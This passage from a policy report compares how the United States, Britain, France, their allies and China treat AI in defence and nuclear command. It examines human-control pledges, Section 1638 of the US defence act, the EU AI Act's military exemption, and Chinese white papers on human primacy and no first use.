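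The House Armed Services Committee went into less detail and deferred more to the Pentagon, telling it to update its own directive on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the full House passed its version of the act on 22 July. Congress had not enacted a final text at the start of December, so Section 1638 was the only provision in the table with legal force.

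### The nuclear uses that the government promotes

The government has been promoting AI for several kinds of nuclear work. The fullest public plan is the *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023*, released in March 2024 by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the warheads.

According to Saalman, the NNSA wants to use AI at every stage of a warhead's life. Designers would use it to discover new materials and to simulate how materials behave at very small scales. Faster models would let them compare many more designs and choose ones that are cheaper, more reliable, longer-lasting and easier to make. In the factories, software would collect data from inspections and tests and compare them with simulations, which would help engineers certify that a component meets its requirements. The NNSA would also use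 AI in stockpile surveillance, the routine examination of existing warheads for signs of ageing.

This work has depended heavily on computing since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Laboratories could no longer detonate a warhead to check that its design still worked, so they relied on simulations, experiments without a nuclear explosion, and records of past tests. AI fits easily into this system. It is less dangerous here than in early warning, because scientists have months to check a surprising result and no president has to act on it immediately. The main risk is false confidence, for example if a model trained on old data missed an unfamiliar kind of decay.

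The Genesis Mission, a broader science programme Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, uses AI to speed up research in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials, semiconductors, and nuclear fission and fusion energy. The nuclear research in that list concerns power rather than weapons, but the NNSA also takes part in the mission. Saalman cites its contribution, along with the national laboratories' use of OpenAI's models, as a sign that AI is entering the management and security of the stockpile. In NSPM-11, Trump also told the Energy Secretary to use the mission to develop AI for national security, with private companies as partners. He did not say whether that includes warheads, but the Energy Department's main national security work is nuclear.

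Strategic Command has proposed uses closer to a launch decision. In October 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told an intelligence conference that better AI would help the United States integrate its conventional and nuclear forces and coordinate with allies. He warned that NC3 would need strong protection against hackers. Cotton wanted AI to inform decisions faster, but said "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

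Cotton was more specific in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 26 March 2025, two months into Trump's second term. He wrote that Strategic Command "will use" AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he asked for data scientists and for advanced software that works at several levels of classification. He also saw a chance to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that adoption was still at an early stage. He then repeated the 2022 promise word for word. He did not explain whether people would use the time saved to think or to decide sooner.

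American researchers also regard AI as a threat to the country's own nuclear forces. A May 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could help an enemy find American missile submarines, which are the hardest part of the arsenal to destroy. It suggested exploring missiles on road vehicles as a supplement. AI would then affect the size and design of the nuclear force without being part of it.

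### Preventing others from misusing AI

The United States has a separate policy on CBRN misuse, the use of AI by others to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told agencies to study and reduce the risk, particularly from general-purpose models that could make such weapons easier for non-experts to design or acquire. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a report on how AI could help people build CBRN weapons and how the government could use AI to counter them. The report covered nuclear and radiological threats only where they shared features with chemical and biological ones. This emphasis is understandable, since a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply even if it gives instructions.

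The October 2024 memorandum required the NNSA to test AI models systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, working with the National Security Agency and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated advanced models. In November the institute set up a taskforce to coordinate such tests, with members from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories, among others.

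Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 as a barrier to American leadership in AI. In June his administration announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and critics feared that its work on safety would suffer. The July 2025 AI Action Plan still addresses misuse. Its warning about "novel national security risks" (p. 22) covers much the same weapons as Biden's order and adds explosives.

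When Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum, he also cancelled its instruction to the NNSA to test models. NSPM-11 requires agencies to develop methods for testing the AI systems they use themselves, and to help companies protect their models from theft. It does not mention CBRN weapons.

### What still stood in December 2026

The Biden administration wrote the 2022 posture review, and the Trump administration has neither endorsed it as a whole nor repealed it. The Trump administration did not publish its own review in 2025. In February 2026, Saalman found it unclear whether the review's commitment to keep a human in the loop was still policy, but noted that nobody had explicitly overturned it.

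NSPM-11 did not overturn the promise either. The posture review came out two years before the memorandum that Trump rescinded, so it can hardly count as guidance associated with that memorandum. But Trump also ordered the Pentagon to make "all relevant policies and guidance" consistent with NSPM-11, and officials could use that instruction to revise the promise.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that by the summer the Pentagon was revising its nuclear employment guidance, which directs how the armed forces plan to use nuclear weapons. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the new head of Strategic Command, were leading the review behind it. In August, Colby said he wanted to give the President "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises in which American survival is not at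 stake. The new guidance would give tactical weapons and limited strikes a larger role, and might put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces.

These plans concern which weapons to use and against what targets, and they do not settle whether the 2022 sentence will be kept. They could make that sentence more important, however, because a president comparing many limited options in a fast-moving regional war will probably depend more on planning software than one choosing among a few large, prepared attacks.

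There is a good case that the promise still holds. A posture review does not lapse when a president leaves office, and no public document has withdrawn this one. Cotton repeated the sentence to Congress under Trump, when he was the commander responsible for carrying out the promise. Saalman points out that his words were consistent with the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control, which does not need renewal to remain in effect. Section 1638 also remains law unless Congress repeals it. A president also has little to gain politically from giving a machine a power that now belongs to the President alone.

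Those who consider the promise uncertain have stronger evidence from 2026. The administration has cancelled the only executive document known to have turned the promise into a prohibition on AI, and in its January strategy it told the armed forces to accept more risk in return for speed. Cotton's testimony predates both decisions, and he no longer commands the nuclear forces. His testimony also described policy but did not create it, so his successor could describe it differently without contradicting any order from Trump.

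Each side is right about a different part of the promise. It is fairly safe to assume that a person will still authorise a launch and that people will carry it out, because Section 1638 supports this and no American official has publicly proposed otherwise. The promise to keep people in the work that *informs* the President is much weaker. Congress left that word out in 2024, the framework that contained it is gone, and the promise now depends on the 2022 review alone. A new posture review could keep the words "human in the loop" but apply them only to the launch order, which would remove the American promise about early warning and decision support.

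## Britain, France and their allies: separate defence strategies and an explicit nuclear pledge

Britain and France each have a civil AI strategy and a separate plan for the armed forces, and most of their large allies do something similar. Unlike the Pentagon, the British defence ministry put its promise about nuclear weapons in its published AI strategy. The one-sentence promise rules out less than people often assume.

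### Britain's two strategies

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan for the economy. Its three parts cover investment in skills, data and computing; the spread of AI to every industry and region; and regulation. It gives defence only a few lines, mainly on work with NATO and a new Defence AI Centre. The government left other defence matters to a separate strategy, which it told the Ministry of Defence to publish within three months.

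The Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) on 15 June 2022, about nine months after the National AI Strategy. Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, called it "a key element of the National AI Strategy", so it is officially part of the national plan, although a different department wrote it.

Wallace wanted the armed forces to adopt AI "at pace and scale", first with mature tools and later with the results of new research. In a May 2021 exercise, the army used AI on an operation for the first time. Soldiers gave a machine-learning program data on the terrain and surroundings, and it cut their planning time considerably. The ministry reported that the plans were at least as good as the human team's.

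The ministry described a scale from human-operated machines to highly autonomous ones. For most military AI, it wrote that the right amount of human control depends on the system, the mission and the circumstances, but for nuclear weapons it made a promise that applies in all circumstances.

### The nuclear sentence

That promise comes in a passage on deterrence. The ministry first says that AI could encourage "machine-speed escalation", in which automated systems react to each other faster than leaders can intervene. AI could also help leaders model a crisis in more detail and avoid a miscalculation. The ministry then promises that, however Britain uses AI in its "strategic systems", it will always keep "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons. It encourages other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

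The ministry does not define "strategic systems", but in this passage the term must include the nuclear forces and probably the networks that support them. The ministry therefore leaves itself free to use AI in these systems, though it does not announce any such use.

"Political control" is also narrower than having a human in the loop. It means that an elected leader decides, and in Britain only the Prime Minister can authorise nuclear use. If software classified a radar track as an incoming missile without the kind of human check that Petrov made in 1983, Britain would still be keeping its pledge, because the Prime Minister would control the response.

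In a 2022 joint paper with France and the United States, Britain made a broader promise than in its defence AI strategy, extending it to "informing" a nuclear decision. Neither document lists the actions its promise covers. Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree on human control of nuclear decisions but have yet to define which actions it requires.

Britain has less reason than the United States to delegate early warning to faster software. All its nuclear weapons are on submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol and hard to find, so a Prime Minister who receives an uncertain warning can wait. Each new Prime Minister also writes sealed orders for the submarine commanders to open if an attack has destroyed the government. This is an unusual form of human political control, because the Prime Minister decides long before any sensor detects an attack.

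Ministers have added little since 2022. Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked in Parliament about AI in nuclear command. Lord Coaker, a defence minister in the Labour government, confirmed that research on AI was under way and repeated that only the Prime Minister can authorise nuclear use. He declined to go further because ministers, by long custom, do not discuss the details of nuclear command. His answer ruled out a machine that authorises a launch but did not exclude AI from the systems around the weapons, so UK Defence Journal's headline, *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, goes beyond what he said.

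In its December 2023 report on AI in weapons, *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee urged the government to lead an international effort to prohibit the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Such a ban would go much further than the 2022 sentence, which does not rule out such use.

### From the 2025 defence review to the 2026 letter

*The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (UK Government, 2025), written by three outside reviewers, calls for an immediate shift towards AI and autonomy "within the UK's conventional forces". It also recommends a protected fund for military AI and a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to link sensors with weapons. Keir Starmer's government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations.

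The review's chapter on the nuclear deterrent does not mention AI. It describes British nuclear policy as unchanged and repeats that the Prime Minister's sole authority keeps the weapons under political control. That fits Britain's 2022 promise about AI, but the review does not mention the promise.

The reviewers' own plans make it difficult to separate "conventional" forces cleanly from nuclear ones. They want NATO's conventional and nuclear forces to work together more coherently. They also endorse Atlantic Bastion, a Royal Navy plan to guard the North Atlantic against Russian submarines with uncrewed vessels and AI-powered acoustic detection. The navy presents the plan as defence against a growing underwater threat, but some Russian submarines carry nuclear missiles, and Moscow may worry that a network which finds one kind of submarine could find the other. Russian planners could therefore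 see a system that Britain classes as conventional as a threat to their nuclear deterrent.

The Ministry of Defence's most recent general statement on AI is *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff published on 10 June. Its tone is closer to Hegseth's than to Wallace's. The signatories warn that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries, ask staff to "be bold", and promise the most advanced models at every level of secrecy as soon as possible. A new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce is to work on intelligence, the electromagnetic environment, planning and drone swarms. Unlike Hegseth, the signatories keep the words "responsibly and ethically" and promise a legal and ethical framework.

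The letter does not restate the nuclear pledge. The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, since the letter was meant to get staff to use AI and says little about weapons policy. It still has some bearing on the nuclear forces, because one of its five signatories was Maddy McTernan, the Chief of Defence Nuclear. The letter also requires each area of defence to write an action plan in response to a forthcoming "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", and under recent reforms the nuclear enterprise is one of the ministry's four areas. The nuclear plan might cover only submarine maintenance and office work. The signatories also promise an assessment of how AI "reshapes deterrence risks and opportunities", but do not say whether it will be published.

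In 2022 the ministry planned to refresh its strategy after two years, but four years later it was still promising a replacement. The nuclear pledge therefore remains in a document that the ministry plans to replace, and the new document will show whether the ministry still wants to make that pledge in the context of AI.

Britain has moved faster on funding and partnerships. The UK Government's *The Defence Investment Plan*, from the end of June 2026, states that AI, autonomy and uncrewed systems "are no longer capabilities of the future". According to Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, the plan gives autonomous systems more than $6.6 billion by 2030. They also report that Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister that summer, secured access in August to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where Britain can train military systems on battlefield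 data, and in September announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

### France: defence inside the national plan, then outside it

France's first AI strategy covered defence. In March 2018 Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, delivered the report on which President Emmanuel Macron based the strategy. Villani chose health, transport, the environment, and defence and security as the four priority sectors.

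The defence ministry then wrote its own plan, which Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, presented in April 2019. The ministry published a fuller report by its AI task force that September. According to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), the task force argued that France would miss a major technological turning point if it failed to bring AI into its forces. Parly also promised that France would not let a fully autonomous machine decide who lives or dies.

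The task force set seven priorities: decision support and planning, intelligence, collaborative combat, robotics, cyber operations, logistics and maintenance, and administration and health. Nuclear deterrence is not one of them, although the nuclear forces could eventually use advances in decision support or intelligence.

In 2024 the ministry created an agency for military AI, AMIAD, to develop systems and speed up their adoption. AMIAD has worked on AI for jamming equipment and on a supercomputer. It also oversees an agreement with Mistral AI, a French company that will supply the forces with models and software, first for maritime surveillance and later for intelligence, cyber operations and networks. France plans to spend €2 billion on defence AI by 2030.

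The French government wants domestic suppliers so that no foreign state or company can restrict its military AI. Britain's Ministry of Defence, by contrast, promised in the June letter to seek access to the leading American models. Cole and Wilkinson report that some officials in London worry about a "kill switch", meaning that Washington could cut off technology that British forces depend on. The two countries already differed in this way on nuclear weapons, since Britain's submarines carry American-made missiles and France builds its own.

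Only the French president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Macron reaffirmed this in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, assuring French citizens that no other government would share the decision even as he announced more warheads and a larger role for European allies in French deterrence. This rule does not settle what software may do before the president decides. The clearest French promise on that point is in the 2022 joint paper, so France has made its nuclear commitment on AI through diplomacy, which fits the wider pattern. Britain is a partial exception because it also made one in a defence AI strategy.

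### Allies without nuclear weapons

Germany, Japan, Canada and Australia have no nuclear weapons, so they cannot make pledges about their own. But they depend on American nuclear protection, and some of them help run the forces that provide it.

| | Civil AI plan | Defence AI document | Connection with allied nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | National strategy, November 2018; updated December 2020 | Papers by the services, including an army paper of 2019 | Its air force trains to deliver US nuclear bombs |
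| Japan | National strategy from 2019, since revised | Defence ministry's basic policy on AI, July 2024 | Relies on US nuclear protection |
| Canada | National strategy, 2017 | Defence department and armed forces strategy, 2024 | Shares missile warning with the US through the joint command NORAD |
| Australia | Action plan, 2021; National AI Plan, December 2025 | Defence research report on a method for ethical AI, 2021 | Hosts Pine Gap, which receives data from US early-warning satellites |
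| NATO | None | AI strategy, October 2021; revised July 2024 | Plans for nuclear use by the alliance |

Germany kept defence most separate from its national AI strategy. The 2018 strategy barely mentioned the armed forces, and the 2020 update mainly raised civil funding, from €3 billion to €5 billion. German politicians have discussed military AI mostly in terms of autonomous weapons, and successive governments have said they want to outlaw those outside human control.

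Japan's defence ministry published its first AI policy in July 2024. The ministry chose seven fields for using AI, including target detection, command and control, and uncrewed equipment, and presented AI partly as a way to cope with a shortage of recruits as the population shrinks. In 2025 it issued guidelines for developing weapons that use AI, which require people to remain responsible for the use of force.

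In 2017 Canada became the first country with a national AI strategy, a programme of research funding with no military purpose. Its defence AI strategy followed in 2024 and aims for armed forces that are ready to use AI throughout their work by 2030. Australia also separates military from civilian AI in its administrative rules, exempting the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies from its 2024 policy on responsible use of AI by public bodies.

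NATO's AI strategy covers only defence, so it has no civilian part to separate out. Its members agreed on six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. In 2024 they added generative AI and plans for a shared testing network to the strategy. None of the six principles is specific to nuclear weapons, although NATO calls itself a nuclear alliance.

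The last column of the table shows why these countries' policies matter even for nuclear command. If Canada adopts AI to interpret radar data for NORAD, the AI will affect the warning that reaches an American president. Promises by nuclear-armed states to keep people in control barely cover such contributions, and a general principle such as "reliability" is a weak substitute.

### Why the EU AI Act stops at defence

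The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not apply to systems that are "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption holds whether a ministry or a private company develops or uses them.

Legislators had two main reasons for this exemption. First, the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and governments make common defence policy under separate procedures that preserve their vetoes. The Act is mostly a single-market law. Second, legislators considered international law a better basis for judging the use of AI in lethal force. That judgment can depend on whether a commander has distinguished soldiers from civilians, which product safety rules cannot settle.

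The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells an image-recognition system only to an army does not have to follow the Act, but if a police force later uses the same system to look for suspects, the Act applies. A product sold for both civil and military purposes has to meet the Act's rules for its civil uses. French nuclear forces are outside the Act on any reading, because they are both military and a matter of national security. The Act is not law in Britain, which left the EU before it was passed.

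### The case for separate strategies, and the objection

British ministers make the same legal argument for keeping military and civil AI rules separate that underlies the EU exemption. The Ministry of Defence considers international humanitarian law the right framework for new weapons because it regulates their effects, whatever technology they use. Civil AI rules mostly cover other matters, such as discrimination in hiring or the safety of medical devices. Combining the two would probably weaken one set of rules or make the other confusing.

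Secrecy is the second reason. A health ministry can publish how its diagnostic software works, but a defence ministry that published the same details about a missile-warning system would help an enemy deceive it. Lord Coaker refused to discuss nuclear command on these grounds, and part of this argument is hard to dispute.

Public trust is a less straightforward argument for separate strategies. A separate defence strategy can set out ethical limits that would look out of place in a plan for economic growth, such as Britain's nuclear pledge. Separation also lets civil researchers and patients support AI in hospitals without feeling they are endorsing AI in weapons. But in 2022 the British defence ministry described its "immediate challenge" as making sure that ethical issues and "related questions of trust" did not impede its legitimate development of AI. Critics could fairly reply that concerns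 about public trust should sometimes slow that development.

Critics mainly object that a separate defence strategy takes military AI out of the public debate. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. The Lords committee had already warned in 2023 that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability".

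The ministry replied in the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It promised to share suitable information on classified programmes with Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms", and pointed to the closed briefings it had already given the committee. The committee also wanted annual figures for spending on military AI, but the ministry answered that it could not easily separate AI from the larger programmes that contain it, and compared the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone. It added that defence does not usually consult the general public. It also refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, partly because campaigners might use one as the starting point for a ban.

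The difficulty over spending is real, but the refusal to define autonomous weapons is harder to defend. Without a definition, Parliament cannot easily check what kinds of weapon the ministry is developing.

Still, a single national strategy would not fix this. Britain's defence AI strategy is long and fairly candid, and the Lords could examine it in detail because the ministry had published it. The public cannot see the spending, the classified programmes or the design of nuclear command, and a combined document would leave those out too. Cole and Wilkinson propose a more direct solution, which is mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces deploy AI.

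The objection is stronger where civil and military AI are the same technology. The June 2026 letter proposes that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, help develop ways to check any model from any supplier for military tasks. On 2 December the minister for AI named the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), a joint announcement with the Treasury and the defence ministry. A tax office and a military headquarters could both use the same model from such a company, but the public would have far more chance to question its use in the tax office.

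## China: military AI in the national plan, nuclear weapons mostly left out

Britain and France wrote separate civilian and military AI plans, but China put both into one. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which covers farms, hospitals, courts and the armed forces. China has published no separate defence AI strategy like those of the Pentagon or the British defence ministry. Its position on military AI is spread across this plan, several white papers and a series of statements for the United Nations. Some of these texts discuss nuclear weapons at length and others discuss AI, but they almost never connect the two.

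### Military AI in the 2017 plan

The plan is mainly about economic growth. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council wanted China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020 and to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It made the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for carrying out the plan.

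Military AI is the fourth of the plan's six main tasks, under the heading of "military-civilian integration". The State Council wanted research institutes, universities, companies and arms makers to consult each other regularly, and the civilian and military sectors to pass technology to each other. Civilian researchers would join major defence projects, and the two sectors would share research facilities and technical standards.

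The State Council named three military uses: "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment". "Military deduction" is a literal translation of a Chinese term for war-gaming, in which planners simulate how a battle might develop. The State Council did not say whether these uses extend to nuclear forces. All three could, since nuclear commanders also have to interpret warnings, rehearse plans and maintain missiles.

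Some local governments turned this section into plans of their own. The city of Tianjin drew up the *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated. Tianjin's officials presented the merging of military and civilian research as part of both China's economic strategy and its plans for a strong military.

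The national plan's only nuclear reference is about electricity. Its list of research platforms includes "intelligent security platforms to support nuclear power security operations". The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the platforms may be meant to prevent accidents as much as to keep intruders out. The same list uses "human-in-the-loop", a phrase American officials use for nuclear launch decisions, to describe software for driving vehicles.

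Later civil plans did not fill the gap. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a three-year action plan for 2018–2020 to speed up advanced manufacturing, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation*. Saalman found no nuclear application in it. In 2025 the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* set a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Defence is not among the six fields it listed for the spread of AI, which are science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government, and international cooperation.

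China's division of authority explains at least part of this omission. The State Council runs the civil government, while nuclear units take their orders from the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. A State Council plan for industry would therefore be an unlikely place for rules on nuclear command, whatever the military intended to do with AI.

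### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese strategists describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as a series of stages. A "mechanised" force relies mainly on tanks, ships and aircraft. An "informationised" force connects these through data networks and uses precision-guided weapons. An "intelligentised" force adds AI and automation, so that software helps interpret the battlefield and choose a response.

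In its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the State Council Information Office made this idea part of official policy for foreign readers. It wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and presented this as a worldwide trend to which China had to respond. On nuclear weapons, the office mostly repeated what it had written in 2015, including the promise never to use them first, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* points out. The expected shift to intelligent warfare therefore had no visible effect on China's stated nuclear policy.

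At the Communist Party's congress in October 2022, President Xi Jinping called for "a powerful strategic deterrence force system" and, in the same passage, for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Strategic deterrence includes nuclear weapons, but Xi did not say that the deterrent should use AI.

*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, says that the PLA is now pursuing informationised and intelligentised forces in parallel. The PLA has set goals for 2027, its centenary, and for 2035. Chinese analysts hope that AI will let it "overtake on a curve", meaning that a new technology gives a weaker competitor a chance to skip a stage and pass a stronger one. They expect AI to process data more accurately, improve commanders' understanding of the battlefield, speed up decisions and make war games more realistic.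 Yuan judges that China has not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but is quickly narrowing the gap.

When Chinese military writers explain what AI is for, they usually discuss how shorter decision times help in a dogfight. When they discuss its risks, they usually focus on the danger of shorter decision times in a nuclear crisis.

### Human control of "relevant weapon systems"

China's standard phrase on human control, "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", dates from December 2021, when China submitted the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to a UN conference on conventional weapons. The paper also says that people must be able to suspend these systems at any time, which corresponds to a human *on* the loop. It does not define "relevant", and readers had little reason to think of nuclear weapons because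 the conference was about conventional ones.

In October 2023, China's foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles mostly for civil AI. In one sentence, the ministry asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. On 1 December, Guangming Online (2023), a party-run news site, carried a statement calling for "absolute human control" over the weapon systems concerned, which sounds like a stricter standard. The statement gives no test for absolute control and does not mention nuclear weapons either.

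The exception was Xi's statement with Joe Biden in November 2024 on human control of nuclear decisions.

Five months later, China's foreign ministry returned to the older phrase in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN published on 21 April. It again asked states to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control. It also proposed testing military AI according to its level of risk, with stricter management for riskier systems. Such a scheme would presumably put nuclear command in the highest category, but the ministry did not list any categories.

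The Chinese and English versions of this submission differ only slightly. In English, the weapon systems "must be under human control", while the Chinese original reads, more literally, "ensure that people control relevant weapon systems". Making people the subject of the clause sounds a little more active, but "relevant" is just as vague in both languages. The ministry translates the heading above this clause as "people-centered approach", a phrase Chinese leaders have used about domestic policy for two decades. It expresses a general value and has no technical meaning for engineers or commanders.

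China then published two white papers that deal with both nuclear weapons and new technology. The first, on national security, came out on 12 May 2025. *New White Paper* (Erickson 2025) reproduces it with a rough translation. According to Saalman, the State Council Information Office repeated China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first and announced that China had banned exports of civilian drones for military purposes. The ban restricts a technology that often uses AI, but it does not concern China's own nuclear forces.

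The second is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published on 27 November, the first Chinese white paper on arms control in 20 years. In its section on military AI, the information office wrote that "human primacy must be upheld" and that people must take ultimate responsibility. The office also wrote that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

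Saalman identifies "human primacy" as a new term in the official English translation. It may mean less than it seems to, because the office did not define it and went straight on to say that human beings, not weapons, should be decisive in war, which Mao Zedong had already argued in 1938. The April submission and the November white paper also omit the 2021 requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, a change that has had less attention. An engineer could have tested that requirement more easily than any other in these texts.

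The white paper's long section on nuclear policy does not mention AI. The information office wrote there that China is improving its "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response", but did not say whether software contributes to these, though it could contribute to all of them. The office came closest to connecting AI and nuclear weapons in the introduction, where it listed military AI, missile defence, and activities in space and cyberspace among the developments that threaten strategic stability. It was more direct about chemical weapons, warning of security problems involving AI and chemicals with both civil and military uses.

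China's defence ministry has kept to the new wording. On 11 March 2026, its spokesperson Jiang Bin repeated that human primacy must be upheld and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a journalist's question about the US demand that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of their models, and about reports that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He was criticising American conduct in conventional war, and he made no promise about China's own systems.

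### No first use, a small force and the United Nations

China's government describes its nuclear policy mainly in terms of when it would use the weapons. It promises not to use them first "at any time and under any circumstances", and never to use or threaten to use them against states without nuclear weapons. In the November white paper, the State Council Information Office argued that other nuclear powers should reduce risk by giving up policies based on first use. It added that no risk-reduction measure suits every country, because their forces and situations differ.

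If the priority is preventing first use, a promise to keep a human in the loop is secondary, because a president who keeps that promise can still order a nuclear first strike. China has pressed the other four NPT nuclear-weapon states for a no-first-use treaty since 1994 and repeated the proposal in July 2024.

But a false alarm could lead China to strike first despite its no-first-use policy, because leaders who wrongly believed that missiles were on their way could launch what they took to be retaliation. The risk was smaller when China had little early warning and would probably have learned of an attack from the explosions. It grows as China builds the warning network and develops the faster response that the white paper describes. The question of what information leaders may get from software is therefore becoming more important for China, even if its doctrine stays the same.

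China's second official reason is that its nuclear force is small and purely for self-defence. The information office wrote that China keeps its nuclear capabilities at "the minimum level required for national security" and that they have to survive an attack. A state with relatively few weapons has good reason to fear AI that helps an enemy find them, because each missile it loses is a larger share of its ability to retaliate.

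It is unclear how small China's nuclear force will remain. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"* notes that the white paper was China's first statement of nuclear policy since the rapid expansion of its nuclear forces became public. The information office did not explain the expansion. It argued that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice, a position that suits a government that wants to keep its capabilities secret. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025), Rust, who worked from the Chinese version, writes that greater openness about the arsenal was never likely. This view of transparency also helps explain why China publishes so little about AI in warning systems, since that information would concern capabilities.

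Outsiders know about Chinese nuclear command mostly from secondary sources. Even the *Science of Military Strategy*, a 2020 PLA text that discusses deterrence, gives few details. Saalman cites a report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, which concludes that in a nuclear campaign orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. China is also thought to be building a layered network of radars and satellites to inform nuclear decisions. Saalman suggests that AI would help sort the network's data, but this is an inference from the network's requirements, and China has not announced such a use.

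A third reason is that China distrusts rules drafted by Western governments. The information office wrote that "discriminatory and exclusive" codes from groups of countries cannot replace norms that all states accept, and that the UN should be the main forum. China has therefore not endorsed the declarations of the REAIM summits on military AI. Its diplomats take part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where in 2024 they proposed a treaty to ban "unacceptable" systems, along with measures to reduce the risks of "acceptable" ones.

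Relations with Washington have deepened this distrust. At the NPT review conference in April 2026, Sun Xiaobo condemned "one certain major power, obsessed with supremacy" (*Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, 2026). Mokry sees the white paper more as an attempt to shape the rules for AI, space and cyberspace, where few rules exist, than as an effort to join traditional arms reductions (*China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, 2026).

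Distrust explains why China stays away from Western declarations, but not why its own texts are vague. Chinese diplomats wrote the 2021 and 2025 papers for the UN and could have named nuclear weapons in them.

### The debate among Chinese experts

Chinese scholars have written far more about AI and nuclear weapons than their government has. Many work at universities, some of them military, and they draw heavily on American publications and weapons programmes. Their articles show which dangers Chinese specialists take seriously, but they do not bind the government. When a scholar describes what AI could do for a nuclear force, that is not evidence that China plans to use it that way.

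Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng wrote one of the earliest detailed studies in August 2018, for Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy. According to Saalman's summary, they thought AI could make nuclear relations more stable in some ways. Nuclear-armed states often have to guess each other's intentions, and better reconnaissance would give leaders more reliable information. AI could also help inspectors check nuclear facilities under a disarmament agreement. Chen and Zhu thought the dangers had technical remedies, such as silos strong enough to withstand a first strike.

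Chen and Zhu worried mainly about second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after an enemy has attacked its nuclear forces. Deterrence depends on this ability because a state that expects devastating retaliation has little reason to attack first. They argued that AI could undermine deterrence just by making leaders doubt that their weapons would survive, even if it could not destroy every missile.

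Chen and Zhu gave the example of mobile missile launchers, which survive by moving and hiding. China and Russia feared that American AI would learn to track these launchers. A state that expects to lose its launchers has a reason to fire early or to build more dangerous weapons. The resulting race could push governments into deploying unsafe AI. Chen and Zhu also considered defences, including attacking the enemy's sensors and deceiving its software. But these could make matters worse, since an opponent whose sensors suddenly fail may think that an attack has begun. They wrote that leaders could end up having to choose between attacking too soon and losing the war.

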